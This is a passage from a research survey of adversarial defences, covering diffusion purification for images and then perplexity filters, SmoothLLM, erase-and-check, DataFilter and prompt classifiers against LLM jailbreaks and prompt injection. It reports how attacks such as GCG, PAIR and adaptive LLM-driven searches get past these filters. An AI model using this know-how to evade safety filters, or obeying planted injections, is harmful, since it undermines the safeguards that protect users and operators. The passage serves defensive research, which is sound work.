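MimicDiffusion generates the purified image from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as a guide, so the perturbation has no direct path into the result. The paper reported 92.67% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. But the gradient through the guidance involves second derivatives, which standard software omits by default, and Kassis and colleagues found that the original test had therefore lacked a meaningful gradient. With the gradient restored, accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 copies,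 worse than DiffPure, and to 2.73% when one misclassified copy counted as a successful attack.

Other papers change how the purifier is trained. *ADBM* trains a model to turn noisy adversarial images into clean ones, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* proposes a form of adversarial training for the diffusion model. Both methods give up part of the original appeal of purification, which was that the purifier could be trained without adversarial examples.

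Other papers address how much noise to add. *NADD* (2026) argues that existing purifiers use too little because their designers want to protect clean images, and *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets the level separately for each image. Setting it per image may not help with other kinds of picture. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on screenshots that AI agents read and found that, on web-shop pages, the robustness came from the overall noise level and estimating the level from each input added nothing.

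*TARO* (2026) responds to the smooth attack. It confirms that two standard diffusion purifiers score 0.0% against the attack on CIFAR-10, and reports that its own method remains substantially more robust, including when the attacker prepared the images against a different purifier. Given what happened to MimicDiffusion, the result needs an independent retest before it carries much weight.

### Cost per image

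Nie and colleagues measured the time to process one image on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor:

| Dataset | Classifier alone | With DiffPure | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (t* = 0.1) | 0.055 seconds | 10.56 seconds | 190 times |
| ImageNet (t* = 0.15) | 0.062 seconds | 17.14 seconds | 276 times |

At these speeds, processing a million CIFAR-10 images one at a time would take 15 hours without purification and 122 days with it. Purification time grows in proportion to t*, so stronger purification takes longer. Nie and colleagues describe the method as unsuitable for real-time use.

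Voting over several purified copies takes less time than purifying each one separately would, because a graphics processor can purify them together. On a newer A100, Kassis and colleagues needed 5.29 seconds for one CIFAR-10 copy, 6.54 for ten and 26.53 for 128. On ImageNet, one copy took about 7 seconds and eight took about 25.

The attacker spends more computing time per image than the defender. With ten copies, each attack step on CIFAR-10 takes about 17 seconds, so 100 steps take nearly half an hour. But attackers need only a few images and can prepare them in advance, while the defender has to purify every image that arrives.

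### Beside adversarial training

Lee and Kim compared adversarial training with purification under PGD attacks. On CIFAR-10, with WideResNet-28-10, the best adversarially trained model reached 66.01% accuracy, compared with 55.82% for their improved purifier and 46.84% for DiffPure. The purifiers were more accurate on clean images, at about 90% compared with 87.51%. On the larger classifier, adversarial training had a wider lead under attack, at 69.97% to 56.88%. It also does not slow down each prediction.

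On ImageNet, by contrast, the improved purifier had higher robust accuracy than adversarial training, at 42.15% compared with 39.11%, both on a ResNet-50. This lead is less certain because the attack on the purifier ran for only 20 steps instead of 200. In the later test with WideResNet-50-2, DiffPure reached 29.69%, well below the 39.25% that Nie and colleagues had measured for an adversarially trained classifier of the same design. DiffPure's clean accuracy was higher, however, at 77.02% compared with 68.46%.

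Adding a purifier to an adversarially trained classifier can make it less robust. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made such classifiers more robust, but they relied on adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim used better gradients and found the opposite. One classifier's accuracy under attack was 69.03% by itself, 58.24% behind a purifier with 100 noising steps and 52.97% with 200. The smooth attack reduced the accuracy of another purifier-classifier combination to 0.78%.

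Purification has a better record when the perturbation is fixed beforehand. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that DiffPure and a newer purifier substantially restored a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet after AutoAttack, which had targeted only the classifier. The paper mainly studies a case with the roles reversed, in which people add faint perturbations to their published pictures to stop generative models from editing them, and anyone who downloads a picture can try to purify it. Whoever added the perturbation cannot adapt it to the purifier after the picture is published.

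## Cleaning and rewriting text before a language model reads it

Several image defences have text versions, which Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). A perplexity filter rejects prompts containing improbable text, much as MagNet rejects images that its autoencoder reconstructs badly. Paraphrasing rewrites the whole prompt, as purification reconstructs the whole image. Retokenisation changes only how the text is split into tokens, much as mild compression changes only an image's fine detail.

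They were responding to greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that Zou and colleagues had published earlier that year. GCG automatically searches for a short string that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of that request. The string usually looks like gibberish, and the same one can work on many requests and several models.

Searching for such a string takes a lot of computation because text is discrete. A token, the word or word fragment that a language model reads as one unit, can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made 1% brighter. Gradients are only a rough guide to which replacements to try, so the attacker has to test many. Jain and colleagues allowed 513,000 model evaluations per attack and estimated that an attack takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as one on images. They therefore limited the attacker's computation instead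 of how far the input could change, since nobody inspects a prompt for visible changes.

Discrete input is hard for the defender to handle too, because a sanitiser that alters a single word or character can change what a request means or break a line of code.

### Perplexity filtering

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text x of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

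where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. The model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

A long, ordinary request can hide a short, strange suffix by lowering the perplexity of the whole prompt. If 20 ordinary tokens each have a probability of 0.1 and the ten gibberish tokens after them each have a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity of the whole prompt is 100, but that of the last ten tokens is 10,000. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which scores ten tokens at a time and rejects the prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds the threshold.

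They set the thresholds just high enough to pass every request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests without attack strings. On five small open models from 2023, the plain filter let through at most 1% of GCG attacks and the windowed filter let through none. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and optimised the attack string for low perplexity as well as compliance. The attack now nearly always passed the plain filter, but only 20% of attempts passed the windowed one. Optimising harder for low perplexity made the string useless as a jailbreak. Shortening the string from 20 tokens to ten worked better. Of these shorter attacks, 52% jailbroke the model and 32% passed the windowed filter, so at most 32% did both.

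These results show the weakness of one search method. Attacks that generate natural-looking strings soon got past perplexity filters, as Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*.

The filters also rejected ordinary prompts. The average false-positive rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, was 6.3% for the plain filter and 8.9% for the windowed one. Jain and colleagues consider this unworkable and suggest passing flagged prompts to another defence instead of discarding them.

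### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

To paraphrase a prompt, the operator asks a second language model to reword it and gives the protected model only the new version. The operator hopes the second model will preserve the request without copying the gibberish. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this, with a limit of 100 tokens.

Retokenisation leaves the text as it is and changes how the computer divides it into tokens. A common tokeniser starts from single characters and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together, so that "studying" may become one token. The defence skips a random share of these merges, which might leave "study" and "ing". A GCG string depends on a particular sequence of tokens, so a different division may disrupt it. The table gives attack success rates for both methods, with retokenisation skipping 40% of merges:

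| Model | Request alone | With GCG string | After paraphrasing | After retokenisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | – |
| Falcon-7B | 78% | 70% | – | 78% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the attack's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped only slightly with Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without the attack. That improvement came from GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing and sometimes refused to reword a harmful request.

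Retokenisation was a much weaker defence. It also made Vicuna comply more often with harmful requests that contained no attack, raising the rate from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suspect that models learn to refuse harmful requests that are tokenised normally, and refuse less reliably when the tokenisation is unusual.

Paraphrasing and retokenisation both worsened answers to ordinary prompts. Paraphrasing lowered performance on AlpacaEval by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco, partly because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered a prompt instead of rewording it. Retokenisation reduced Vicuna's win rate against a reference model from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%.

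An attacker with full access to the paraphraser can search for a prompt that makes it output a chosen string. Jain and colleagues did this with Llama 2, which reproduced all ten tokens of an attack string, but they did not measure how often the method works. Against retokenisation, they tried a string of single characters, which the tokeniser cannot split further. This attack succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna, less often than the original attack, and 50% of the time on Guanaco, about as often as the original.

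They concluded that simple filters might protect language models better than they had protected image classifiers, at least until better search methods for text appeared. Nasr and colleagues' 2025 attacks on 12 defences suggest that this advantage has largely disappeared.

### SmoothLLM: random typing errors and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that altering 10% of the characters in a GCG string could cut its success rate to below 1%. Their defence exploits this fragility by taking a vote over noisy copies of the prompt, a technique borrowed from randomised smoothing for images.

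SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes q% of the characters in each. It can insert new characters, replace scattered ones or overwrite one continuous stretch. The protected model answers every copy, and a separate judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. If more than half are labelled jailbreaks, the system returns one of those answers at random. Otherwise it returns one of the answers not labelled a jailbreak.

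Let α be the chance that one altered copy does not produce a jailbreak. The chance that the whole defence succeeds is then

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.3, it succeeds only 15% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely.

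To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack string stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. Their Llama 2 prompts averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. Replacing 5% of the characters changes eight, of which four or five are in the attack string on average. By their formula, α is about 99% if two changes are enough to break the attack, about 50% if it takes five, and under 1% if it takes eight. The guarantee therefore depends on an accurate estimate of k, and it does not apply to an attack that survives any number of character changes.

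With more than six copies and random replacement, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. The defence did less against PAIR, in which an attacking language model keeps rewording a request in fluent English. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

Robey and colleagues also attacked a differentiable stand-in for SmoothLLM and transferred the resulting strings to the real system. These did no better than strings made for an undefended model. This is a fairly weak adaptive test, because the search never ran against SmoothLLM itself.

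Using ten copies means making ten model calls for every prompt. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs about 256,000 calls to produce one attack string, but the operator must make the extra calls for harmless prompts too. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, also fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Heavier changes can make a prompt unreadable, and some judges then count the model's confused reply as a jailbreak.

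### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues wanted a guarantee against every possible attack string up to a certain length. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels a text harmful or safe. In the simplest version, the system checks the full prompt, then removes the last token and checks again, and continues until it has removed d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

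Suppose an attacker adds 15 tokens to the end of a harmful request, and erase-and-check removes up to d = 20 tokens, one at a time. After 15 removals, the filter checks the original request, and if it flags that request, the attack fails. In general, erase-and-check catches P + s whenever the filter catches P, for any harmful request P and any added string s of at most d tokens. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system and has unlimited computing power.

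The certified detection rate is easy to measure because it equals the filter's detection rate on harmful requests with no attack string added. The rate was 92% on 520 AdvBench requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test requests with DistilBERT, a small classifier the researchers trained for the task. Neither figure covers attack strings longer than the certified limit or requests reworded so that the filter no longer recognises them.

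The cost depends on where the attack string may be. For a prompt of 40 tokens, the numbers of checks are:

| Attack that the guarantee covers | Checks |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 611 |
| Up to six tokens scattered anywhere | About 4.6 million |

With DistilBERT, the average time per prompt was at most 0.3 seconds for blocks of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds for six scattered tokens.

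Each additional check adds a chance of a false alarm. If the filter independently misflagged 0.1% of harmless texts, 21 checks would reject about 2% of harmless prompts and 611 would reject 46%. Errors on overlapping texts are not independent, so the real increase should be slower. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, when the system removed tokens from the end, it correctly passed at least 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the system considered blocks anywhere in the prompt.

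Two versions of the method need less computation but offer no guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, and it detected over 90% of GCG attacks on the DistilBERT filter. The other repeatedly removes whichever token makes the remaining text look most harmful. It detected over 94% after nine rounds and wrongly rejected fewer than 4% of safe prompts. The filter alone detected none of the longer attacks, so the erasing helped. However, the attacker had designed the attacks to fool the filter without accounting for the erasing.

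### Re-tests in 2026

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, compared several of these methods on four models. The table gives their attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, the newest of the four. In the adaptive test, PAIR queried the defended system directly and reworded its requests in response. AutoDAN-Turbo is another attack that writes fluent prompts. The last column measures how often the model followed every part of an ordinary instruction:

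| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Adaptive PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | – | 60% | 61.6% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 32% | 32% | 60% | 61.0% |
| Erase-and-check | 10.3% | 6% | 6% | 34% | 34.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 28% | 53% | 31.3% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.4% | 14% | 16% | 46% | 56.2% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 1.0% | 10% | 12% | 38% | 58.0% |

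Semantic smoothing extends paraphrasing by taking a vote across several rewordings, translations or summaries of the prompt. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed it because random character changes reduced performance on ordinary prompts too much. The last row of the table shows Lin and colleagues' own method, which scrambles some characters and words and then rewrites the result into normal text. The versions of both methods in the table use a small trained network to choose the kind of rewriting for each prompt.

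SmoothLLM and erase-and-check roughly halved the share of instructions that the model followed. Robey and colleagues had also tested SmoothLLM on this benchmark and found that performance fell steadily as they changed more characters. The loss on PIQA was smaller, probably because its questions are of a different kind. Many instructions in the instruction-following benchmark set exact conditions, such as writing a letter entirely in lower case, and a few garbled words can make the model miss one.

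The loss with erase-and-check is harder to explain. In the original design, the model answers the unaltered prompt, so only false alarms can reduce its score. Either the filter rejected nearly half of these harmless instructions, or Lin and colleagues' version gave the model shortened text. The 98% that Kumar and colleagues measured may not hold for other prompts, because they trained their DistilBERT filter on shortened versions of similar safe prompts.

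### Why fluent attacks get through

The perplexity filter did nothing against PAIR or AutoDAN-Turbo on Qwen2.5 because their prompts read like ordinary English. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) studied this kind of attack on six newer open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They collected 100 prompts, many of them role-play scenarios or hypothetical questions, from more than 40 public sources. The attacks were static because the attacker could only send queries and did not know which defence was in place.

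Each method assumes that an attack differs from ordinary text in a particular way. A perplexity filter detects improbable wording, which a role-play prompt written as a fluent story does not have. Random typing errors break a string that depends on exact characters, but the model can still understand a story with a few misspellings. Erase-and-check works when removing an added piece of text exposes the original request, but in a role-play prompt the harmful intent runs through the whole text. Paraphrasing such a prompt preserves its meaning, including the harmful intent.

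Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so only Phi-4 and Granite 4.1 left much to improve. These are the attack success rates:

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
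| Self-denoised smoothing | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |

Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill in the gaps, and takes a vote over seven such copies. It halved the attack success rate on Granite but seems to have raised it on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues explain that the visible part of a role-play prompt largely determines the missing part, so the model tends to restore the attack.

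The smaller differences in the table mean little. A perplexity filter can only block prompts, so the rise in the success rate on Gemma 4 with this filter, from 0% to 5%, must be due to chance or to errors by the judge. The rise on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, from 24% to 38%, is statistically significant by itself (p ≈ 0.03), but it is one of 30 such comparisons, made without correcting for multiple comparisons. Pratap and colleagues suggest that typing errors weaken a model's tendency to refuse while leaving the request intelligible. This fits what Jain and colleagues saw when they retokenised harmful requests for Vicuna.

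Pratap and colleagues tested erase-and-check by removing 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt, whereas the certified version removes one token at a time, so they did not test the method's guarantee. The guarantee would not have covered these prompts anyway, because they contain no separate attack string to remove.

### DataFilter: removing instructions hidden in data

Prompt injections give a sanitiser a more definite target. An AI agent summarising a web page should treat the page as information, so any instructions planted there are out of place. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, define prompt sanitisation as finding and removing such instructions before the text reaches the model, while keeping the content the task needs. They warn that ordinary paraphrasing is risky because the paraphraser may follow the planted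 instruction.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes DataFilter, a language model trained to clean untrusted data before another model reads it. DataFilter receives the user's trusted instruction along with the data, and returns a cleaned copy of the data. It needs the user's instruction because some commands are legitimate content, such as a to-do list in an email the user wants summarised. An earlier version that received only the data removed every instruction-like sentence. No attack succeeded against that version on the agent benchmark AgentDojo, but it also deleted useful text.

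To train their filter, Wang and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about 19,000 ordinary examples, each with an instruction and some data. They left one copy of each example clean so that the filter would learn to return harmless data unchanged. In three other copies, they planted an instruction from another example in the data, and the correct output was the data without that instruction. They varied the position of the planted instruction because a real attacker could put it anywhere in a long document. They also cut some of the data short because early versions of the filter tended to invent an ending after deleting an injection.

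AgentDojo gives an agent tasks that involve tools such as email, with injections hidden in what the tools return. Wang and colleagues tested DataFilter on it with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

| AgentDojo test | No defence | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, plain injected instruction | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Attack success, instruction to ignore earlier ones | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Attack success, message posing as a priority | 42.2% | 0.2% |
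| Attack success, message using details of the system | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| User tasks completed without an attack | 81.4% | 79.4% |

With DataFilter, attack success rates on two other benchmarks were between 0% and 4.6%, including on an open model that had followed up to 95% of the injections without it. Usefulness fell by only two percentage points on AgentDojo and not at all on a benchmark of general instructions. Wang and colleagues estimate that the filter adds about half a second per task, increasing running time by 17.5% with GPT-4o and by 4% with the slower GPT-5.1.

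### Adaptive attacks on data filters

DataFilter is a language model, so an attacker can try to give it instructions too. Wang and colleagues wrote several injections that address the filter directly or disguise the planted instruction as clean data. These attacks succeeded between 15.7% and 77.6% of the time without a defence, but at most 1% of the time with DataFilter.

DataFilter was much less effective when a language model searched for the attack. The attacker knew the system and its defences, and used a genetic algorithm in which a strong model repeatedly modified the most promising injections. On AgentDojo, this attack succeeded 83% of the time against DataFilter, compared with 93% against PromptArmor (another filter) and 100% without a defence. Some of the successful injections were worded as a necessary step in the user's task, which made them difficult to detect for a filter trained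 to keep whatever the task needs. Wang and colleagues call this attacker unrealistic but useful as a worst case, and say that DataFilter cannot stop it.

Much weaker attackers can also get past some injection defences. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against an attacker who does not know which defence is in place, has no access to the models' internals and sees only how often each injection succeeds. The attacker uses a language model to write new injections based on that feedback, within a small number of attempts. PIGuard, a classifier for detecting injections, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attack succeeded 28% of the time. Across the defences, attacks worked far more often when the user left the agent to do whatever the content called for, without naming an action. In such tasks, a planted instruction looks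 much like the instructions that the user wants the agent to follow.

Newer filters try to avoid language models that generate text. Datta and colleagues score each sentence by whether it supports or contradicts the user's instruction and the surrounding sentences, then remove those that do not fit. The scoring model writes no text, so an injection cannot make it carry out a task, although an attacker can still try to manipulate the scores. *MINE* (2026) also removes suspicious passages and reports a test against an attacker who knows the algorithm and all its settings. This attacker plants two passages matched to the document's topic, one at each end, so that the attack can still work if the filter removes only one. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on short documents and 23.2% on long ones, where the model answered only 65% of the questions correctly. The researchers designed this attack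 by hand, as Wang and colleagues did in the test that DataFilter passed. An automated search could well succeed more often.

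## Separate classifiers that screen prompts for jailbreaks and injections

DataFilter deletes suspicious passages and passes on the rest. A safety classifier either passes the whole prompt to the protected model unchanged or blocks it. If a novelist asks a chatbot how a Victorian poisoner might have worked, a paraphraser rewords the question and may lose some of its meaning. A classifier keeps the exact wording if it lets the question through, but a false alarm leaves the novelist with no answer.

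A classifier can also classify text by the request it contains, which perplexity filtering and inserting random typing errors cannot do. It could therefore catch the fluent role-play prompts that got past most of the text-cleaning methods, though this depends on what its developers trained it to detect.

### What Llama Guard and Prompt Guard look for

Meta publishes two well-known classifiers with different purposes. One, Llama Guard, detects harmful content. Its current version, Llama Guard 4, is a language model with 12 billion parameters that checks both prompts and responses. It labels them "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories of harm it found, such as violent crimes or self-harm.

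Prompt Guard classifies whether a text is an attack, whatever its topic. It is a small model that screens only inputs. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) lists two sizes of the current version, Prompt Guard 2, with 22 million and 86 million parameters. Nasr and colleagues describe Prompt Guard and two competing detectors, PIGuard and one from the company Protect AI, as variations on the same method. Developers take BERT, a small network that processes text but does not generate it, and train it on a mixture of harmless prompts and known jailbreaks or injections.

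The two kinds of classifier have different blind spots. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, ran several classifiers at their default settings on the same jailbreaks, using the original 2024 version of Prompt Guard. The table shows the share of attacks detected from either the prompt or, for classifiers that also read responses, the answer. The PAIR figures are for attacks on the model ChatGLM3-6B:

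| Attack | Prompt Guard | OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, a widely shared role-play template | 100% | 55.2% | 49.0% |
| Request encoded in Base64 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Prompts from the WildJailbreak collection | 43.8% | 49.2% | 54.0% |
| PAIR | 34.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |

The attacks tested were all static. Prompt Guard caught every AIM prompt, probably because its training data included similar templates, but it missed every request encoded in Base64, which represents text as letters, digits and symbols. Llama Guard caught all the encoded requests but missed half of the AIM prompts. None of the three classifiers caught much more than half of the varied prompts in WildJailbreak.

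### Score, threshold and placement

Most classifiers produce a score D(x), and the operator blocks the input x when D(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Lowering τ catches more attacks and blocks more legitimate prompts. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* shows how steep this trade-off can be. It compares its own detector, MTK, with two others, HSF and HiddenDetect. All three read the protected model's internal activations instead of the text. They detected these shares of GCG attacks:

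| False-positive rate | HSF | HiddenDetect | MTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12% | 3% | 19% |
| 1% | 19% | 52% | 74% |
| 5% | 31% | 83% | 93% |
| 10% | 43% | 88% | 95% |

HiddenDetect looks useful at a false-positive rate of 5%, but at 0.1%, or one false alarm per 1,000 legitimate prompts, it catches only 3% of attacks. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, which is why Carlini and Wagner asked researchers to report at least the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

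The operator also chooses where to put the classifier. A classifier that screens prompts can stop an attack before the model runs or an agent acts. Screening the model's answers can catch attacks whose prompts were disguised, because the answer may still be plainly harmful. Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers can screen both prompts and answers.

In Chang and colleagues' tests, checking the model's answers as well as the prompts added little. They selected jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B. Llama Guard 4 caught 59.2% of them from the prompts alone and 64.8% when it also checked the answers. The same change raised the total for OpenAI's service from 43.8% to 45.5%. A classifier that doesn't recognise a harmful request may well not recognise the answer to it either.

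Small differences in these results are weak evidence. For another model, GPT-3.5-turbo, the paper lists Llama Guard's detection rate as 69.4% for prompts alone and 69.1% for prompts and answers together, although by the paper's definition the second figure cannot be lower than the first.

### Ten image detectors and one combined classifier

Image researchers had tried separate detectors years earlier, and Carlini and Wagner tested ten of them in 2017. Three were additional neural networks trained to recognise adversarial images. Three used principal component analysis, which describes data by its main directions of variation. Two applied other statistical tests, and two checked or classified images after adding randomness or blur.

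Against the trained networks, Carlini and Wagner used the combined classifier with an extra "adversarial" class that had defeated Gong and colleagues' detector. Suppose that the image classifier gives each of its N classes a raw score Z_F(x)ᵢ, and that the detector gives a score Z_D(x), which is positive when it considers the image adversarial. The combined classifier G keeps the N class scores and adds one more:

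G(x)_(N+1) = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ.

If the highest class score is 8 and the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If the detector's score is −0.25, the extra class scores only 6 and the image passes. Multiplying by the highest class score keeps the extra class on the same scale as the others, which is necessary for the attack to balance fooling G against changing the image as little as possible.

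One of the detection networks, by Metzen and colleagues, takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input. It caught 99% of images from two older attacks on CIFAR-10. The stronger Carlini–Wagner attack reduced this to 81%, with a false-positive rate of 28%, even though the attacker did not know about the detector. When the attack targeted the classifier and detector together, it evaded the detector completely. This took 34% more distortion than fooling the undefended classifier, but the changes were still invisible.

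Hiding the detector's parameters gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one detector on each half and attacked only one. The resulting images also fooled the other detector 84% of the time, and 98% of the time when the attacker allowed 28% more distortion.

Some detectors had learned a quirk of the data. One, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, used the least important principal components, where adversarial MNIST digits differed clearly from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the images' black borders, where natural digits almost never have bright pixels but typical attacks change the pixels slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

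The most resistant detector randomly switched off parts of the network, ran the image through many times and measured how much the predictions varied. It looked fairly robust against the first adaptive attack, which used a combined classifier, and still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner found that the variation score was poorly scaled for their search. They replaced it with the average loss over several fixed copies of the randomised network, and the attack then succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the required distortion rose about fivefold but remained imperceptible.

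### Adaptive attacks on prompt detectors

Text is discrete, which makes gradients hard to use, so Nasr and colleagues mostly avoided them. They attacked prompt detectors with a search instead. A language model proposes new wordings for an injection, the defended system processes them, and a second language model rates the result from 1 to 10. The first model then receives the most promising attempts, together with this feedback, and tries to improve on them.

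They tested four detectors on AgentDojo, using 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Three of the detectors were Prompt Guard, PIGuard and the one from Protect AI, and the fourth was Google's proprietary Model Armor. The attacker received the detector's confidence score, learned whether it had raised an alarm, and could make up to 800 queries per case. Success meant that the agent carried out the attacker's task. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the results were:

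| Detector | User tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

The medians count only cases in which the search succeeded. Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed attack, a standard template included with AgentDojo. PIGuard blocked that template every time and resisted the search best, but with it in place the agent completed only about half as many of its users' tasks.

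The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of detector. Without a detector, the search succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, and the fixed attack never did. Adding PIGuard lowered the search's success rate to 49%, and Model Armor lowered it to 56%, but Prompt Guard left it at 75%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break these combinations too, but they did not test this.

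Many of the successful injections read like routine office procedures and contained nothing obviously malicious. A detector that flagged every such text would also flag a lot of ordinary business mail. Using several detectors at once did not stop the attacks either, much as combining three image detectors had added little.

Of the other eight defences, three added instructions to the prompt, three trained the model on examples of attacks, and two depended on a hidden test. One of these last two, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the data. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call must have come from the data, so MELON raises an alarm. Without using any knowledge of how MELON worked, the search succeeded against it 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, because it happened to find injections that took effect only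 in the original run. Using full knowledge of the method raised the success rate to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The entrants did not know that some of the agents had defences. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the site showed whether each attempt had succeeded. Humans and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in each. Among the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

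For a defender, the share of scenarios that someone eventually breaks is a more useful measure than the success rate per submission. The per-submission rate for Protect AI's detector with GPT-5 rounds to 0.0%, yet the paper reports that participants beat every challenge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with Prompt Guard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). A filter that only blocks text can hardly help an attacker, so this difference probably reflects who attempted each challenge and how often they resubmitted a working attack.

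*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences and bypassed all of them, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

### False positives

The fall in completed tasks suggests how much harm false alarms can do. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues do not report what share of harmless texts each detector flagged, but even a modest rate per text can spoil a large share of tasks, because an agent may read many texts during one task. In some test cases, Protect AI's detector misclassified the secret that the attacker wanted to steal as an attack and removed it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep their small gain in robustness if operators tuned them to an acceptable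 false-positive rate.

False-positive rates look very low on easy prompts. Chang and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 1,000 harmless prompts, such as a request for help writing to a professor. Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1% of them, Prompt Guard 0.6% and OpenAI's service 2.2%.

Harmless prompts about sensitive subjects are a harder test. A shopkeeper may ask which shoplifting methods to look out for, in much the same words a thief would use. The MTK paper set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, then tested it on prompts of this kind from OR-Bench, a benchmark of questions that models tend to refuse unnecessarily. SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to judge the prompt, flagged 55% of them. HSF flagged 32%, HiddenDetect 6% and MTK 2%. Adding similar prompts, labelled harmless, to SelfDefend's training data reduced its rate to 26%. The same change also made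 most of the other detectors miss more attacks.

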